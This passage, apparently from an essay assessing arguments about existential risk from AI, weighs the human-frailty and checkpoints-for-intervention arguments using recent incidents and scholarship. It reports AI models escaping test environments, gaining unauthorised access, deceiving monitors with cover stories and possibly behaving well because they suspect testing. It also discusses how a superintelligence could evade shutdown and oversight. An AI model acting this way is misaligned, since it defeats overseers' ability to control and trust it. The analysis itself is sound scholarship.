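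Outside evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason. The size of the effect is uncertain. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

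A defender can reply that people chose to delegate the work and remain responsible for checking it. Anthropic said Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. If a flaw in a future model came from a badly supervised experiment, the bad supervision would be a human failing.

This reply preserves the claim that frailty is always involved, but it makes the remedy harder. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company said it screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is over 21,000 blocked actions, from a stream of more than 370 decisions a second. Even a very careful group of people couldn't read every decision, so software has to do most of the screening.

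Monitoring software has to work even when an agent's reasoning is misleading. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the real people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic, where a company monitor would probably have missed the model's conduct because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. Like people who study takeovers, those who design better monitoring have to ask how a capable system might get past it, though a critic may call their work ordinary engineering.

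### Catastrophe without a takeover

Scholars have also described slow-moving disasters like Boudreaux's. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and reinforce one another. These harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

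Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, that need weakens, and people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power.

Kasirzadeh's account supports the Argument from Human Frailty. In line with the fourth premise, ethicists and regulators already have reasons other than existential risk to reduce many of the harms she lists. If these harms can add up to a catastrophe, then reducing them is also work on existential risk.

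Gradual disempowerment fits the argument much less well. A company that replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so may be acting sensibly, and so may a government that wants to keep up with other countries. A defender can call the result a collective frailty, but making individuals wiser or less selfish would not remove the competition, and governments might need new kinds of agreement to restrain it. The scenario also requires AI that can replace people in most of their work, which is close to the definition of AGI, so anyone who stopped studying AGI scenarios, as the conclusion recommends, would have to stop studying this one.

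Neither account requires extinction, so both describe existential risks in Ord's sense but not necessarily in the paper's.

### One chance, and failings without a cure

People usually learn to use a technology safely by making mistakes with it. Investigators study a plane crash, airlines change their procedures, and later flights are safer. Swoboda and colleagues object that this may not work for AI. If superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably have only one chance to respond correctly, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

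The defender can answer that this assumes the scenario in dispute, and that failures in weaker systems will serve as warnings first. AISI's incident was one such warning, and the institute has since worked on its security and monitoring. Whether such lessons carry over depends on whether stronger systems fail in similar ways and whether tests reveal those failures. Järviniemi and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, produced no attacks for them to analyse in their replays, but they think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

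Some frailties may also be incurable. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people's physical and mental limits prevent them from adequately monitoring or managing AGI. They add that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, assess the danger so differently that at least one camp of experts must be fundamentally wrong. They suggest that humanity may therefore need more drastic steps than the argument allows.

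A defender can reply that people can make a failing less dangerous without curing it. A checklist helps prevent accidents even though it doesn't improve the pilot's memory. Fallible people would also have to design any drastic steps and carry out the research on takeovers, which is a fair reason not to be overconfident in that research. But the same reason applies equally to ordinary precautions, and the fifth premise depends on those precautions being nearly enough.

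## The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people can stop the danger from AI, which the Argument from Human Frailty attributes to people themselves. Its proponents accept, at least for the sake of discussion, that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with human ones. But they argue that it could destroy humanity only if people first made several choices that allowed it to, and that people could choose differently each time.

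### Three versions

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version in his book *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that anyone can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and his advice is "don't build one".

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on humans intervening at a much later point. In 2016 he responded to the idea of AI wiping out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues add in a footnote that Schmidt seems to have changed his mind. At a Wall Street Journal event in 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of a superintelligence. An off switch is little help against people who misuse AI, since they want to keep it running.

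The most developed version of the argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They list three ways in which one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive until machines could run everything from the mines to the chip factories. The researchers expected that to take a long time, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. An AI could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to build such systems.

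### The reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues combine these sources into one argument.

1. The development of a superintelligent AI that threatens humanity would require passing through several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI at all, giving up control over the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
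3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or mitigate the risk.

*Conclusion:* people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making appropriate decisions at these points.

Strictly, the argument is invalid, because an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" a risk may only be an opportunity to mitigate it. Deleting "or mitigate" would fix this. The bigger problem is that we may fail to prevent extinction even if we can, so the conclusion is no objection to worrying about it. Smoking is dangerous even though smokers can quit, because many don't.

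People who fear extinction from AI mostly accept the argument's conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues quote Bengio and others, who wrote in 2024 that there is a responsible path "if we have the wisdom to take it". A critic who uses the conclusion as a reason to neglect the risk needs the further premise that people will use their opportunities without much special effort. Swoboda and colleagues leave this premise out of their reconstruction, although several of their objections are objections to it.

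### Checkpoints as warning signs

The Noema essay gives checkpoints a second function that the reconstruction omits. Richards and colleagues call them "red flags" that would show when a hypothetical risk has become pressing enough to "need to be prioritized". They think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely but possible, and they support some research on it. They object only to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics before any red flags appear. They compare it to asteroids, which could also end humanity and on which governments spend relatively little.

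This claim is more modest than the reconstructed conclusion. It requires only that visible changes come first and leave enough time to act, not that people could defeat a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues never answer it directly, though they argue that new AI abilities can appear unexpectedly, which would make some warning signs late. But unlike an ability hidden inside a model, the shift to a fully automated economy would be obvious, because machines would be replacing the world's miners, lorry drivers and factory workers.

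Waiting for a flag can leave too little time to find a remedy. If researchers need 15 years to learn how to control very capable AI, and the flag goes up five years before they need the answer, work that starts at the flag will finish ten years late. Richards and colleagues give no estimate of either period. The flags may also be in the wrong places. AI has begun to take over AI research well before robots have taken over mining, but the essay does not list the automation of AI research among its checkpoints.

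### Once a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints by whether they come before or after a superintelligence exists. Only the decision to build one comes before. They think the other four would probably fail because, as in their extinction scenario, a superintelligence could foresee and counter people's attempts to intervene. It could, for example, find its own resources, influence public opinion and enter systems it had not been given access to. Switching it off could also do great damage if power grids and banks had come to depend on it.

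Much of this does not follow from the definition of superintelligence alone, which covers only a machine's intellect. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose if it starts with a lone king against a full set of pieces. An AI could likewise be more persuasive than anyone alive and still fail to persuade a guard who has orders not to listen. The authors' account of what a superintelligence could do is enough to show that Schmidt is too confident, but not that control would be virtually impossible.

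The paper's answer on resources also misses part of the point about dependence. An AI with money could pay for chips and electricity, but people would still be producing them. This dependence gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, though it could do that without obeying them. It could cooperate until machines could replace human workers, then turn on people.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the published version of the paper cites but the preprint does not, covers the physical side of the late checkpoints. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team set aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and examined whether it could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was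 conclusively an extinction threat. They found that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or deliberate extreme warming. Either would be immensely difficult to bring about, and neither could happen by accident.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. It would fail if it lacked any one of these, which helps the checkpoint argument because people would have to deny it only one. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. Unlike an off switch, these precautions would help even if nobody had recognised the AI as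 dangerous.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that the decisive event is the loss of control, because an AI that already ruled over people could take its time acquiring whatever it still lacked. If that is right, an AI that had secured control could use it to meet the remaining requirements, so the four are not separate barriers.

### Would people notice?

Schmidt's expectation that people would notice is more plausible if trouble starts with weaker machines, as it did in 2026. In July OpenAI said that its models had escaped a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection.

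These systems were far from able to take over. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current AI could not cause humanity to lose control. It would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. People were therefore warned while they could still respond, and to some extent they did. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. State legislators called the behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

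Later warnings may be harder to interpret. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Experts also disagree about what should count as a warning. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that experts have no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

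### Before anyone builds one

Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build a superintelligence a more promising checkpoint. For it to work, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate so that nobody builds it. They doubt that people will do either. They cite 2022 research on large models that acquired abilities their developers had not predicted. They add that developers understand little of how their models work, and that tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

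Particular dangers, at least, have turned out to be somewhat easier to recognize than this suggests. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. But OpenAI was judging a model it had already built, while Pinker's advice requires judging a model before it exists, when unpredicted abilities are a much greater problem.

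Swoboda and colleagues' main evidence on cooperation is the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments for six months. Brookings quotes the letter's question of whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". No laboratory joined the pause, and developers built more powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that laboratories that would not stop while profits were still limited are unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes are highest.

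That conclusion is a little too quick, because a laboratory that refused in 2023 may have done so because it thought the danger was remote. Its refusal doesn't show what it would do if its own tests found evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how developers could stop together, cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts could agree so widely partly because the question didn't define "sufficiently dangerous".

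### Bans and oversight in *AI Survival Stories*

In *AI Survival Stories*, a later philosophical paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) put the burden of proof on optimists, asking anyone who expects humanity to survive AI to explain how. They describe four ways it could happen: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would. The ban corresponds to Pinker's checkpoint, and the fourth way, which they call oversight, corresponds to Schmidt's.

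They see the same obstacles to a ban as Swoboda and colleagues: no consensus about the danger, strong temptations to continue, and a race in which a developer that stops leaves the benefits to its rivals. They think one of the more plausible routes to a ban is an accident that is large, clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. The incidents of 2026 were unlikely to set off a ban because they did limited damage, and companies could attribute part of it to badly configured tests.

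On oversight, Cappelen and colleagues have a better objection than the Swoboda paper does, because theirs does not require an AI that outwits everyone. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor, a switch or a monitoring program, and small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one fatal failure would be about 5 per cent over 50 years and about 63 per cent over 1,000. Because they consider a few thousand years, they can be pessimistic about safeguards that would look excellent to someone planning for this century. Safeguards could improve as AI does, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new dangers outpace the safeguards.

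They also show that success at one checkpoint can undermine another. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. The Checkpoints Argument leaves out the effect that using one opportunity to intervene can have on the others.

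To estimate the overall risk, they multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk is 6.25 per cent. The risk is about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, and 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. A critic who relied on a ban and oversight alone would need to give each a 90 per cent chance of working to bring the risk down to 1 per cent.

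Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest in a commentary that mass job losses from rapid automation could create the political will for a ban. In a reply to this and three other commentaries, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy comes to depend on it. Their last point also counts against the Noema essay, because each step towards an automated economy gives people a chance to reconsider but also makes it harder to turn back.

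Kate Vredenburgh points out that if the risk is accumulative, in Kasirzadeh's sense, no single year of development may look alarming. This challenges the assumption that checkpoints are distinct, since people may never face a moment that obviously calls for a decision. Swoboda and his coauthors respond that caution would still require a ban at some point, though they admit it may be hard to tell when.

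The other two commentaries question the size of the risk. Rory Svarc observes that states have conflicting goals without always destroying one another. The authors reply that deterrence works only between roughly comparable powers. Leonard Dung argues that the four stories leave out other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AIs restraining dangerous ones, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. The authors accept this but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much.

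### The decision to build in 2026

In July 2026, many of the people who would have to stop building AI asked for the means to do so. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As The Decoder noted, the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

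The signatories write that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. This supports Swoboda and colleagues' point about cooperation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such tools would have to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities around the world, and perhaps later enforce a global moratorium. When Pinker says "don't build one," he assumes that someone can decide for every developer.

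OpenAI soon had a chance to act by itself. On 18 August it announced a pause in some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The restriction may have been a sensible precaution. But OpenAI responded to a model reaching its own threshold by putting conditions on the release, which is much less than the checkpoint argument needs.

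Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories went further in September and endorsed slower development. None of them had joined the pause in 2023, so this was a change in what they were willing to support. An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) that month said companies kept building despite their worries because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

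By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the most advanced systems for internal use.

A developer that withholds a model from release has already built it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic did not plan to release but used heavily for coding and other work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack, which came from unreleased models, is a good example.

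A law could remove American companies' fear of losing to one another. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill is close to what Pinker advises, but Congress has not passed it, and an American law alone would not stop developers in China.

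The two governments would have to agree to that. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that both saw a need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which is relevant to the weapons checkpoint. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, so neither country has a text to hold the other to.
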